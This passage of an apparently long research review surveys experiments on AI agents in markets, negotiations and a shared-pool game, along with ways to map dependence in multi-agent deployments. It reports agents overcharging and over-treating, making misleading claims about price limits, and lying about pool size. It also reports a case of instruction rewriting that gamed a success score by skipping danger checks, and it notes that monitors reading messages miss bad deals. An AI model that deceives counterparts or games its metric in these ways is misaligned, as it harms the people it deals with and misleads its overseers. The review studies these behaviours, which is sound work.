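People cheated often, but the agents cheated either nearly always or hardly ever, depending on their instructions. An expert over-treats when it gives the expensive treatment for a small problem. This earns it no extra money if it can charge the high price for the cheap treatment anyway, and the profit-seeking experts consistently chose the cheap one. Experts told to care about fairness over-treated much more, perhaps because the extra cost brought their earnings closer to the consumer's. These experts over-treated about 22 percentage points more often when consumers could recognise them from earlier rounds.

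The consumers looked mainly at prices. With self-interested experts, reputation and no rules, they earned 55 in total over the 16 rounds, though they would have earned about 102 by staying out of the market. They also tended to choose the same expert, the cheapest one. Without rules or reputation, experts who had any customers averaged about three each, compared with 1.5 in the human experiment.

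The fraud rates are probably more reliable than the paper's income figures. If every big problem goes unsolved, the eight agents together can expect to earn at most 12 per round, but the self-interested markets without reputation reportedly averaged about 15. The study also used only one model, which is no longer at the frontier.

Telling experts to be fair worked better than any of the rules tested in the longer markets, but the expert's owner writes those instructions. Without rules or reputation, fair experts earned almost nothing, while experts given no objective earned about 2 per round. With verifiability, fair experts earned 0.85 and those with no objective earned 0.69, so an owner would have had a financial reason to choose a fair expert.

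### When the informed agent has to persuade

To profit from its knowledge, an expert in this market only has to persuade the consumer to accept its price, while an informed agent in a negotiation has to influence what the other side offers.

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of agents bargain over cheap goods such as rice and soap. The seller had a minimum price and the buyer a maximum, and a deal was always possible. In each of up to six rounds, both agents sent a message and an offer. If the offers met or crossed, they traded at the midpoint. Sometimes both agents knew both limits, sometimes only one did, and sometimes each knew only its own. The researchers tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, with 80 negotiations in each condition.

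GPT-5.2, one of the five models tested, rated the informed agents' honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against their own interest). When only one side knew both limits, that side averaged between 1.01 and 1.26, meaning it typically made misleading claims. The uninformed agents scored between 2.25 and 2.69 for credulity, slightly above the neutral score of 2. In a negotiation where each side knew only its own limit, an Opus seller that could accept $1.32 for a loaf of bread claimed it couldn't go below $2.30.

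Yet the informed agents got less of the surplus than their uninformed counterparts. The buyer took between 58 and 70 percent when only the seller knew both limits, and the seller took between 62 and 68 percent when only the buyer knew them. Bargaining theory predicts the opposite. The researchers attribute the result to uninformed agents making demanding offers and informed ones conceding towards them, but they didn't test this explanation separately.

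They then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own profit. Training only the buyer cut the price by about 45 percent of the surplus and lowered the buyer's honesty score by about 0.35. Training only the seller raised the price by 35 or 47 percent, depending on the training method, and lowered the seller's honesty score by 0.44 or 0.72. With the more aggressive method, the average price exceeded the buyer's limit, so buyers lost money on average.

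Trained agents also closed fewer deals, which wasted gains that both sides could have shared. After one model learned both roles by playing against itself, total welfare fell by 4 to 14 percent of the surplus in the conditions with one-sided information. The largest loss came from two trained agents facing each other, according to the paper's main text, but from a trained seller facing an untrained buyer, according to an appendix.

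The trained agents' messages gave little warning of a bad deal. In one negotiation, their messages were as bland as the untrained model's, but they agreed on $6.50 for salt that the buyer could have bought elsewhere for $6.17. A monitor should therefore compare offers with the agents' limits as well as read their messages. The training results come from one small model with its step-by-step reasoning turned off, and the honesty scores depend on a language model's judgment.

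### Paying for what the buyer can check

A delegator that can measure results can pay for them, as Sreenivas and Larson propose. But a good result doesn't prove that the delegatee did the work. Malenfant automatically rewrote the instructions for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to raise its team's score. Success rose from 22.2 to 100 percent, while the share of cases in which agents paid for a danger check fell from 51.1 to 0.3 percent. The new instructions relied on a pattern in which the most attractive option was always the dangerous one. Success dropped to 12.5 percent when Malenfant broke the pattern, and to zero when he reversed it.

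Verifying the work itself has different limits. In Erlei and Meub's market, verifiability rules out overcharging and, in theory, should also prevent under-treatment. If an expert charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one, it makes a profit of 1 either way and has no reason to choose the wrong treatment. Consumers should therefore look for experts who make the same profit on both.

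The GPT-5.1 consumers didn't do this. In the one-round markets, experts with no objective charged about 4 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one, so they made more from the cheap one, and every consumer bought from them. Self-interested experts charged about 5 and 9, which gave them equal profits, and no consumer bought from them. Verifiability helps only if the buyer can work out the seller's incentives from the prices, so a delegator may need a fixed rule for this calculation.

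Buyers can also pay for something they can count, such as characters. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* shows that charging by the character removes the reason to misreport tokens, but the buyer still can't use it to verify which model wrote the text. A delegator can split a task until each result is easy to check, but this requires more coordination.

### Liability and reputation

Liability was the most effective rule in the one-round markets. Every consumer took part because the expert had to solve the problem. Self-interested experts and those with no objective still overcharged, but this only moved money from consumers to experts and left no problems unsolved. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), an earlier simulation study, also found full participation and widespread overcharging under liability.

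In both simulations, the program enforced liability perfectly. In a real dispute, the buyer would have to prove that the seller did too little, which the buyer can't judge, and would also need someone to hold liable. Zhang and colleagues found that individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of the 17 shadow APIs they identified, and four of the services had already closed.

Reputation works only if past customers can tell whether they got good work and report it honestly to future customers. In Erlei and Meub's study, consumers could recognise an expert only from their own dealings with it. In theory, reputation shouldn't reduce cheating in a market with a known last round. An expert has no reputation to protect in round 16, the last round, so it will cheat then whatever happened in round 15. That leaves it no reason to be honest in round 15 either, and the same reasoning applies to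 every earlier round. People still cheated less when consumers could recognise them, but the effect on AI agents was mostly small and inconsistent.

Public ratings could reach more buyers, but they are easy to fake. ERC-8004 is a set of public registries where AI agents can list themselves and rate one another. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined its use on three blockchains up to May 2026. After the study removed ratings that appeared to come from groups of fake identities, 15.8 percent of rated agents on Ethereum had no valid feedback left, compared with 77.9 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 86.8 percent on Base. *AgentValve* (2026) warns that an agent that bases payments directly on such scores could risk any amount of money, because the registry doesn't limit the agent's losses.

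### Inspecting an idea without keeping it

Sometimes a seller can't prove the quality of its product without giving it away. A buyer won't pay for a new method before seeing it, but may not need to pay afterward. The economist Kenneth Arrow identified this problem decades ago. *NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting AI agents inspect the method inside a trusted execution environment, which is hardware designed to keep outsiders from reading or changing what runs in it.

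The buyer gives its agent a maximum budget, and the seller gives its own agent the idea. Inside the secure environment, the seller's agent reveals the idea and the two agents bargain. If they agree, the system releases the idea to the buyer and the payment to the seller. If they don't, it deletes the whole session, so the buyer's agent keeps no copy of the idea, whereas a human investor who rejected it would still remember it.

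In the model, an idea might be worth 100 with the buyer's help and 40 if the seller develops it alone. Without protection, the seller keeps it secret and gets 40, while the buyer gets nothing. With protection, they split the additional 60 equally, so the seller gets 70 and the buyer gets 30. The arrangement can still work if the agents make some mistakes, because the budget limits how much the buyer can overpay and the seller's agent can refuse a low offer.

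The buyer's agent still has to judge the idea, so this remedy is weak for credence goods. A rejected offer may also leak information if it shows the buyer that the seller has solved a problem the buyer thought was impossible. Above all, the hardware has to be secure. Stephenson and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may be able to extract secrets from it, and suggest splitting each secret among several providers that face penalties if they collude. Their formula for the maximum value of a secret this could protect is unreliable, because they start from a condition in which a larger group of colluders is less likely to be caught, but the limit they state assumes the opposite.

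## Do current AI agents exploit the advantages they hold?

An agent may do better than its counterpart because it has a stronger position or because its model bargains more skilfully. The difference matters to owners, because a better model may do little for an agent whose problem is having only one supplier.

### An advantage described in words

A simple way to test the effect of bargaining position is to tell an agent that it is strong or weak and see whether the price changes. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) did this with the sale of a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000, so an even split was $230,000. People who bargained over the same house in an earlier experiment settled at a median of $230,000. Four small OpenAI models, each bargaining 100 times against a copy of itself, settled at medians between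 $225,000 and $228,500.

The researchers then rewrote the instructions to create six scenarios: a strong seller, a weak seller, a strong buyer, a weak buyer, both sides strong and both sides weak. The strong seller had a house in high demand and no need to sell quickly, while the weak seller wanted to sell during a recession "come what may". The strong buyer had several other houses to choose from and no deadline. The weak buyer had young children, a wife pressing him to move and no other house in mind.

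The table gives the median price in thousands of dollars when the agents also had details of the house and of recent sales nearby.

| Model | Strong seller | Weak seller | Strong buyer | Weak buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 232.5 | 232.5 | 230.0 | 233.8 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 235.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 | 225.0 |
| o4-mini | 226.3 | 235.0 | 235.0 | 233.8 |

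A strong seller should get a higher price than a weak one, and a strong buyer should pay less than a weak one. In 16 such comparisons, including the versions without details of the house, the stronger position got a better price in two, a worse price in three and the same price in 11.

Shah and colleagues also fitted a curve to each agent's offers to measure its peak concession, the fastest rate at which it gave ground. They report that models given details of the house generally conceded more when they held the stronger position. As a buyer, o4-mini conceded fastest when it had the advantage. GPT-4.1-nano behaved more sensibly in the version without details. As a buyer, it scored 0.26 for peak concession when strong and 0.73 when weak, on a scale from 0 to 1.

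These results are weaker evidence of a failure than they look. The strong buyer's other houses cost "around the same price", but the instructions gave no figure for what the buyer would get by walking away, and the weak buyer lost nothing by waiting. The two price limits also stayed the same. Under the outside-option principle, an alternative shouldn't change the price unless it is better than the deal ordinary bargaining would produce. Both strong and weak buyers were told to aim for $225,000, the lowest price the seller would accept, which may explain why so many deals ended there. The study gives human results only for the neutral version of the game, so it can't show whether people would have made more use of the advantages described.

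### Patience stated as a number

Agents responded much more clearly when the advantage was part of the payoff formula. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), a buyer and a seller negotiated a quantity of goods and a total payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. Each agent had a patience value of 0.9, 0.7 or 0.4, which both agents knew, and every round of delay multiplied an agent's profit by its value. For an agent with a patience of 0.4, a deal in the third round was worth 16 percent of the same deal in the first.

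The study covers 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the main set, each model bargained against a copy of itself. Buyers got 70.9 percent of the profit when their patience was 0.9 and the seller's was 0.4, and 40.2 percent when those values were reversed. Bargaining theory predicts about 91 and 13 percent. The agents therefore used their advantage, but the split moved only about two-fifths as much as predicted. All nine models divided the profit more evenly than the theory predicts.

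Liang and Xu call patience the strongest driver of how agents divide the profit because it accounts for 90 percent of the variation in the buyer's share that their experimental factors explain. But those factors explain only about 15 percent of the total variation, so patience accounts for about 14 percent of the total. The calculation also leaves out which company made the model, though buyers averaged 70 percent of the profit with Alibaba's Qwen models and 40 percent with OpenAI's.

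An owner can write a patience value into the prompt that differs from its true patience. Liang and Xu tested whether this improves the owner's results. When the true patience was 0.9, all nine models did best on average as sellers if the prompt gave the true value, but five of the nine did better as buyers with a lower value. When the true patience was 0.7, seven of the nine did better as sellers if the prompt overstated it as 0.9. An owner can therefore give its agent some leverage by changing the stated value, at least in this experiment, where the other agent received the same number and had no reason to doubt it. A real counterpart would have to judge patience from behaviour and might not believe a claim.

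The agents also lost about a third of the available value, after accounting for patience, through delay and other losses. They took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in theory, and 2.63 even when the buyer's patience was 0.4. Neither side had any alternative to a deal, so the experiment covers only this one source of leverage. It doesn't test whether the same models would make good use of a second supplier.

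### Knowing what the other side wants

An agent might fail to use an advantage because it doesn't notice that it has one. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, looked for this problem in negotiations over a car. The two agents had to settle ten terms, including the price, model, warranty and delivery date, and random weights determined how much each side cared about each term. In some negotiations, one or both agents received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. With this list, an agent should be able to give way on terms it cares little about and demand something valuable in return.

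The researchers scored each deal from 0, where an agent would rather walk away, to 1, its ideal outcome. When only the seller had the list, the seller's average score fell from 0.446 to 0.402 and the buyer's rose from 0.650 to 0.719. The share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13 to 22 percent. When only the buyer had the list, neither score changed much.

The agents, which ran on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, understood the list. By the middle of a negotiation, informed buyers were right about more than 70 percent of the priorities they attributed to the seller in their written reasoning. But sellers mostly used this kind of knowledge to move their offers towards what they thought the buyer wanted, without getting anything comparable in return. Where the two sides wanted different options, such as different models of car, the buyer got the option it wanted in 63 to 91 percent of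 cases, and sellers that conceded didn't charge a noticeably higher price. The final price depended far more on the first price either agent mentioned than on how much each side cared about price.

Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to write down, before each offer, what they would give up and what they wanted in return. This made the offers tidier, but the deals were no more efficient, and the share of failed negotiations among informed agents rose from 13 to 20 percent.

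The study sets a high standard for strategic behaviour, arguing that an informed agent should push the other side down to the worst deal it would accept. But knowing what the other side wants isn't leverage in itself, because that side can still refuse and make its own demands. A fairer test is whether the list helped the agent that had it. It didn't help sellers, although their loss is small enough to be due to chance.

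### Taking without having to ask

In these negotiations, an agent could gain only what its counterpart agreed to give. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tested agents that could take more without such agreement. In its simulation, SovSim, four agents share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Each agent can take up to $30 per round, in steps of $3. Whatever remains then doubles, up to a maximum of $120, so the group can take $60 every round without shrinking the pool. If less than $12 remains, the pool is permanently lost.

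An agent's payoff for a round is a third of what it took plus a quarter of what the group left. Taking another $3 therefore adds $1 to an agent's payoff but lowers every agent's payoff, including its own, by $0.75. The agent gains $0.25 overall, while the other three lose a total of $2.25. A selfish agent that expected only one round should take as much as it could, but over 12 rounds it does better to keep the pool from running out.

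Borah compared four versions of the game:

- In the equal game, all four agents choose at the same time.
- In the boss game, three workers choose first. The boss sees what they took and then chooses, with the same $30 limit.
- In the king game, the king also chooses last but can take everything that three peasants have left.
- In the misreporting game, the king first tells the peasants how much is in the pool. The figure can be false, and the peasants know this.

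In the equal game, ten of the 11 models tested kept the pool going for all 12 rounds in every run. The other, o4-mini, did so in two of five runs. The table shows how much each model's survival rate, the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds, fell from its rate in the equal game.

| Game | Average fall, six main models | Average fall, all 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| Boss | 53.3% | 34.5% |
| King | 76.7% | 72.7% |
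| Misreporting king | 86.7% | 87.3% |

The six main models are GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5, o3, o4-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. The full set of 11 adds DeepSeek-V3.2, Mistral Large 3, Grok 4.1, Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash. Four of these five survived the boss game in every run, so the average fall in that game is much smaller across the full set.

The models behaved very differently as king, which the averages don't show. GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Flash kept the pool from running out in all five runs of the king game, while Mistral Large 3 and Gemma 3 27B took everything in the first round of every run.

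### Greed or shortsightedness?

A king that empties the pool appears to exploit the peasants, but it also harms itself. Suppose the peasants take $12 each and leave $84. A king that takes all of it gets $28 and then nothing for the rest of the game. If it takes $24 instead, the remaining $60 doubles to $120, and the king earns $8 plus $15, or $23, that round. If the peasants keep taking the same amount, the king could do this for 11 rounds and take everything in the 12th and last, for a total of $281.

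The models that emptied the pool did badly. In the king game, a group of GPT-4o-mini agents together earned an average of $42, about a sixth of what each agent earned in the equal game. Yet when Borah asked the model 50 separate questions about how much an agent could take without shrinking the pool, it got every one right. In another quiz, each of the six main models chose the sustainable plan over an immediate grab at least 92 percent of the time. As in the car negotiations, models that answered questions about the situation correctly didn't always act on their answers.

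GPT-5 used the boss's position far more profitably. Its boss took about $30 in nearly every round, while its workers took only about $9 each, so the pool didn't run down. By the payoff formula, the boss earns about $26 a round and each worker about $19. Everyone would earn $20 if they split a sustainable $60 equally. The boss was allowed to take no more than a worker could, but it gained from choosing last, after the workers had left it room.

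In the runs that lasted, GPT-4o's king took about $15 to $20 a round until the last round, when it took about $75. It wrote that there was no longer any need to preserve the pool. Human annotators had classed 90 percent of this king's sampled reasoning as prosocial, meaning concerned with the group as well as the king itself. But its restraint in the early rounds is poor evidence of good intentions, because a selfish king that planned ahead would also hold back until the end.

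Among the six main models, kings that could lie about the size of the pool announced a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds. Five of the six models typically understated the pool, which would encourage peasants to take less. The pool lasted an average of 3.8 rounds when kings could lie and 4.5 when they couldn't, which was not a significant difference. However, with the option to lie, the king's average take rose from about 56 to 65 percent of what the peasants left, and payoffs became less equal. Lying may be less common in other settings, because the instructions told the king that the figure didn't need to be true and asked it to explain its "strategy" for the announcement.

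### The human experiment behind the game

Borah adapted the game from an experiment that James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker reported in 2011. They divided 280 people into 70 groups of four, and each group played once. Some groups had equal players, some had a boss and some had a king. In half of the versions, the $120 started as common property that players could take from. In the other half, each player started with $30 and chose how much to put into a shared fund. The payoffs were equivalent, but by Borah's account human kings took an average of $18.16 when the money started as common property and $0.63 when it started as private. The way a game describes ownership can therefore greatly affect how people play.

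In the first round of the king game, GPT-4o took $17.40 on average, close to the human figure. o3 took $12.60, GPT-5 took $25.80, Llama 3.3 70B took $60 and GPT-4o-mini took $72.60. But the people had no later rounds to protect, so GPT-4o had a much better reason to hold back, and taking a similar amount doesn't show that it was equally considerate. The human benchmark also needs checking against the original paper. Borah labels one set of figures as the total the peasants left in the pool, but the numbers are consistent only if they are what each peasant left of the $30 it could have taken.

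The experiment with AI agents has several limits. Each model played each game only five times, and the main runs used a setting that makes a model choose its most likely answer, so the five runs were sometimes identical. All four agents in a group ran on the same model, and a GPT-5 king might behave differently with peasants that took more or less than GPT-5 peasants do. The agents couldn't talk, punish one another or leave, so the weaker ones lacked the usual ways to resist.

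Borah also reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of the remaining pool the dominant agent took and how long the pool lasted. Some of this follows from the rules, since an agent that takes nearly everything ends the game. A more useful check replaced the words "king" and "peasant" with neutral names. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini behaved almost exactly as before, so stereotypes about greedy kings don't seem to explain their behavior.

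### What a stronger model adds

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured skill in *The Automated but Risky Game* by pairing nine models in every combination to bargain over real products, including electronics, vehicles and homes. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew an estimate of the wholesale cost. The buyer had one of five budgets, ranging from 20 percent below the wholesale cost to 20 percent above the retail price.

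OpenAI's o3 was the best bargainer overall, and the much older GPT-3.5 was the worst. GPT-4.1 made 13.3 times as much total profit as GPT-3.5 from selling the same products. Among six versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the larger ones got better prices as both buyers and sellers.

The seller's model affected the average discount more than the buyer's model did. Changing the seller's model moved the discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, while changing the buyer's model moved it by at most 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was the seller. As a seller, GPT-4o-mini made the highest profit per sale but less total profit than several other models because it completed few sales.

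Larger budgets made buyer agents settle sooner and get smaller discounts, even though they were instructed to get the lowest possible price. A larger budget should never hurt a buyer when the seller can't see it. Here it seems to have made the agents bargain less hard, so an owner who sets a generous spending limit may pay more as a result.

In an experiment by Liang and Xu, position mattered more than skill. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 sold to the weaker GPT-5-mini, the buyer got 35.2 percent of the profit. When the models swapped roles, the buyer got 52.3 percent, a difference of about 17 percentage points. Reversing which agent was more patient moved the buyer's share by about 40 points, from 26 to 67 percent. The comparison is rough because it depends on how large an advantage the researchers chose. With a patience of 0.4, a deal loses 60 percent of its value each round, and a smaller gap in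 patience would presumably have had less effect.

Bargaining skill is also hard to rank on a single scale. Qwen3-Max was Alibaba's strongest model in the study, but it kept only 27.3 percent of the profit when selling to the strongest models from OpenAI and Google. Google's Gemini 3 Pro kept 47.9 percent as a seller and 66.7 percent as a buyer. Liang and Xu contrast this with Project Deal, a demonstration in which Claude agents traded the real belongings of Anthropic's employees, and stronger agents sold for more and bought for less. A stronger model may well bargain better than a weaker one from the same company, but not always better than a weaker one from another company.

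The clearest danger for an owner with a weak model is a deal that loses money. In 19.2 percent of cases, the three weakest models in Liang and Xu's study agreed to contracts that left one side worse off than no deal, although they had been instructed to refuse them. The rate was 0.6 percent for the middle group and zero for the strongest. A counterpart could profit from such mistakes without leverage.

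### Why the findings conflict

These results seem hard to reconcile with the hold-up experiment by Yao and colleagues, in which every buyer that could set the price after the seller had invested offered almost nothing. Other agents barely reacted to having a stronger position, and some gained nothing from knowing more than their counterpart.

Comparing each result with the theoretical prediction for that game resolves part of the conflict. In theory, an agent making a single final offer should take almost everything, while an exchange of offers should usually leave something for both sides. The buyers in the hold-up games behaved just as theory predicts, while Liang and Xu's agents moved about two-fifths of the predicted distance. The house sale has no clear prediction because its instructions didn't specify what the advantage was worth. The remaining difference is that agents used their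 leverage fully in the hold-up games but only partly in Liang and Xu's.

Part of the explanation might be that newer models are better at exploiting their advantages. These studies can't rule this out, because none of them ran the newest models in an open negotiation. The hold-up games used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, whereas the house sale used small models from 2024 and 2025. But GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro also split the profit more evenly than theory predicts. Miceli-Barone and colleagues' negotiations included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and the better-informed agents still got the smaller share. In SovSim, GPT-5 lost the pool in every king game, while the older GPT-4o never did.

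Another possibility is that agents use leverage when they can see its value in numbers. Agents in the hold-up games received the exact payoffs for every outcome and made full use of their position. Liang and Xu's agents received the patience values and the payoff formula, and made partial use of theirs. The house sellers and buyers received only a description and mostly ignored it. This ordering fits the explanation well, but numbers alone can't be enough, because Miceli-Barone and colleagues' informed agents had both sides' exact price limits.

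The format of the game probably matters at least as much. A buyer that names a final price only needs to work out what the seller will accept, and a king needs no one's consent. In an open negotiation, an agent has to keep pressing its advantage over several rounds while the other side makes its own demands. The car negotiations suggest that agents struggle with this, because they understood the other side and still made concessions without getting anything in return.

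Conversation seems to matter less than the exchange of offers. When Liang and Xu removed all messages and let agents send only numbers, the average split hardly changed, but the splits for some models shifted. With GPT-5-mini on both sides, the buyer's share rose from 41.9 to 51.3 percent.

Prompts can also push agents toward or away from exploiting an advantage. The $225,000 target in the house sale may have hidden any effect of leverage. Erlei and Meub found that telling experts to care about fairness nearly eliminated under-treatment. But Yao and colleagues removed the explicit instruction to maximise profit from some of their games without changing the results, so a missing profit instruction is unlikely to explain the whole conflict.

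The best explanation for this evidence is that current agents readily take what the rules let them take on their own, but are much less reliable at extracting it from another party that can respond. This explanation is tentative because the studies differ in several ways at once.

### Tests that would separate the explanations

A better experiment would give the same models one job in several versions. In the example with A, B and C, A can hire C for 40 before B starts, which would leave A with 60. One version would tell A only that another capable supplier is available, while another would tell A that hiring C would leave it with 60. In both, A would have to be able to hire C and keep the 60, so that the advantage was real.

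The experimenters could then have A make a single final offer in some runs, and have A and B exchange up to ten offers in others. In theory, the price should be just above B's cost of 20 with a single final offer, and between 30 and 40 with an exchange, depending on how C's offer enters the bargaining. The experimenters should compare each result with the prediction for its format, because a higher price in the longer negotiation wouldn't by itself show that A had failed to use its leverage.

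If the model's age matters most, current models should come close to the prediction in every version, and older ones should fall short even with a final offer and exact numbers. If stated payoffs matter most, each model should improve sharply when A learns the value of its alternative. If format matters most, models that do well with a final offer should fall short when they exchange offers, even when given the same numbers. Repeating the runs without messages would show how much conversation contributes, and repeating them with and without an instruction to maximise profit would show how much the prompt contributes.

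Every model would have to play both A and B. With Qwen3-Max on both sides, the buyer got 91.4 percent of the profit in Liang and Xu's study, so an experimenter who tested it only as a strong buyer could easily mistake a habit of the model for using leverage. Asking A in a separate conversation what it would earn without B would also help. If A answers 60 and then pays B 50, it has recognized its advantage but failed to use it. If A can't answer, it may never have recognized the advantage.

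For the shared pool, a small change to the king's instructions would help distinguish greed from shortsightedness. They could state that taking $84 now earns $28 in total, while holding back until the last round earns about $281 if the peasants keep taking the same amount. If the king then stopped emptying the pool, it had probably been failing to plan ahead. If it still took everything, poor arithmetic would no longer be a good explanation.

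## Can dependence be read from the structure of a deployment?

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose which agent held the stronger position. Nobody assigns positions in a working deployment, so an owner has to work out which agents depend on which others by looking at what resources each task needs and which agents can supply them.

### Drawing the map

An owner can do this in six steps:

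1. List every task and the steps it needs, along with resources such as data, logins, computing power and money.
2. For each step and resource, record which agents can supply it, including agents that the deployment doesn't use at present.
3. Draw an arrow from each task to the steps and resources it needs, and from each of those to the agents that can supply it.
4. Mark AND-dependence where a task needs all of several things, and OR-dependence where any one of several suppliers would do.
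5. Write the switching cost beside each alternative, in time as well as money.
6. Take out one agent at a time and see which tasks nobody can finish.

In the last step, the owner has to repeat the check until no more tasks are lost, because each lost task may have been supplying another. The second step is probably the hardest, because an agent may advertise skills it lacks. It is safer to count an agent as an alternative only after giving it a trial job.

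Suppose a firm sells company reports and sends its agents 1,000 subtasks a month. Every report needs all four kinds of work in the table, and each kind currently has one agent.

| Work | Share of subtasks | Agents able to do it | Time to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | 70% | 6 | Minutes |
| Analysis | 20% | 2 | One day |
| Formatting | 8% | 4 | Minutes |
| Filing with the regulator | 2% | 1 | Three weeks |

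The search agent does 70 percent of the work, but the firm could replace it within minutes. Although the filing agent does only 2 percent, it holds the only account the regulator accepts, and the firm couldn't complete a report for three weeks if the agent stopped working. The filing agent therefore has far more power over the firm than the search agent.

### Graph position

Some measures of dependence use only the shape of the graph. A cut point is an agent whose removal leaves some of the remaining agents with no route to others. Betweenness counts how often an agent lies on the shortest route between two others. A computer can find both quickly, even in a large graph, but relying on either can lead to a wrong conclusion about which agent the others depend on.

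In the earlier network of a writer, a checker and two analysts, only the checker could check the report. The checker still isn't a cut point, because removing it leaves the writer connected to both analysts. The map needs tasks and steps as well as agents, because arrows between agents alone don't record that the report needs checking as well as analysis.

Bozzo and Franceschet point out that betweenness ranks the middle agent first in the earlier line of five, even though that agent's neighbours have the stronger bargaining position.

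Central agents can still have influence by passing on information, and there is some evidence of this among language-model agents. In *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026), agents chose whom to consult while they answered questions and debated. False claims from central agents reached more of the network, and true evidence from them did more to improve everyone's accuracy. The effect of this inequality depended on whether the prominent agents were also the competent ones. The experiment shows that an agent's position affects what other agents believe, but it didn't test whether central agents got better terms. It also suggests that a map of the system can go out of date without a redesign, because the agents may change whom they rely on.

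### Concentration of supply

A second kind of measure looks at how few suppliers do the work. Economists often square each supplier's share and add up the results. The sum is 1 if one supplier does everything and close to 0 if many small suppliers divide the work. For the firm in the table it is

0.70² + 0.20² + 0.08² + 0.02² ≈ 0.54.

Nearly all of this comes from the search agent, and the filing agent adds 0.0004. Anyone using the index to look for dangerous suppliers would therefore start with the search agent, which is the easiest to replace.

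The index works better if the owner calculates it separately for each kind of work and uses what agents could supply instead of what they supply now. The index for filing is then 1, while the index for searching is about 0.17 if the six search agents have equal capacity. The index still leaves out switching costs and how much the firm loses when a step fails.

In real systems, too, an agent's share of the work can differ from its contribution. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) describes a system in which agents of different sizes propose ways to do a task and vote on one another's proposals. When the agents had no shared memory, the largest agent contributed most to accuracy in every type of task, although the system didn't always choose it most often to do the work. Its votes helped the system pick good proposals from smaller, cheaper agents. Adding a shared memory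 lowered the largest agent's contribution and generally raised that of the smaller ones.

### What a group would lose

The third kind of measure starts from what each group of agents could earn. In the example of A, B and C, before B starts, A and B together can earn 80, and A and C can earn 60. All three together can also earn 80, because A needs only one data supplier. Every other group earns nothing.

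An agent's removal loss is the value the group loses when that agent leaves and the rest adapt. With all three agents, the group earns 80. Without A, nobody can sell the report, so A's removal loss is 80. Without B, A turns to C and the group earns 60, so B's removal loss is 20. Without C, the group still earns 80, so C's removal loss is zero.

The Shapley value, which averages what each agent adds over every order of joining, takes the smaller groups into account as well.

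| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 20 | 60 |
| B, A, C | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **50** | **20** | **10** |

The Banzhaf index averages what an agent adds to each group it could join, regardless of joining order. A adds nothing alone, 80 to B, 60 to C and 80 to the pair, so its average is 55. The same calculation gives 25 for B and 15 for C. These figures add up to 95, more than the group can earn, so they can rank the agents but can't be used directly to divide the money.

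The core is the set of divisions under which no group of agents could do better by dealing only among themselves. A and B can earn 80 alone, so they must receive the full 80 between them, which leaves C with nothing. A and C can earn 60 alone, so with C receiving nothing, A must receive at least 60, which leaves B with at most 20. In the core, the price A pays B can be anywhere from 20 to 40, a range that includes both of the prices that bargaining theory gave for this situation.

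The Shapley division is outside the core because it gives A and B only 70 between them, when they could earn 80 without C. It is a reasonable way to share credit, but it poorly predicts what A and B would agree to.

### Why an idle supplier matters

C has no removal loss and gets nothing in the core, but its availability limits B to 20. If C didn't exist, losing B would reduce the group's value by 80 instead of 20, and every division of the 80 between A and B would be in the core.

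An owner who used removal loss to cut costs might drop C because its removal loss is zero. A would then expect 40 from an equal split with B, down from the 60 or 70 that the two bargaining theories predicted with C available. A's owner could therefore pay C nearly 20 or 30, depending on the theory, to stay available and still gain. Testing the removal of pairs of suppliers as well as single ones would catch such cases. Removing B and C together loses 80, though their separate removal losses add up to only 20.

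The values also change during the job. Once B has started, the switching cost reduces what A and C can earn together from 60 to 30. This raises both B's removal loss and the most B can get in the core to 50. A map drawn before the work begins therefore understates B's later leverage.

You also can't tell from removal loss who bears the loss. If A pays B 40, A keeps 60, the same amount it would keep by hiring C. If B left, A would lose nothing, and the whole loss of 20 would fall on B. To measure how much A depends on B, the owner has to compare A's earnings with and without B.

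These measures also treat each agent as either in or out of a group. De Luca criticises the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index for this, because it leaves out what agents do individually, including acting against one another. B might stay in the group and leak A's files. In the earlier example, that leak causes A a loss of 50, although B's removal loss is only 20.

In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) report a similar gap in teams of language models. Some agents did little of the visible work but had enough control over the process that corrupting them made the whole system collapse. The map should therefore list what each agent could damage as well as what it supplies.

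### Hidden suppliers

All these calculations assume that the owner knows where the work comes from. In the earlier case, two data agents both bought their data from D. If neither agent mentioned D, A's map would leave it out. Each data agent would appear to have no removal loss, and the map wouldn't show that losing D would stop the job.

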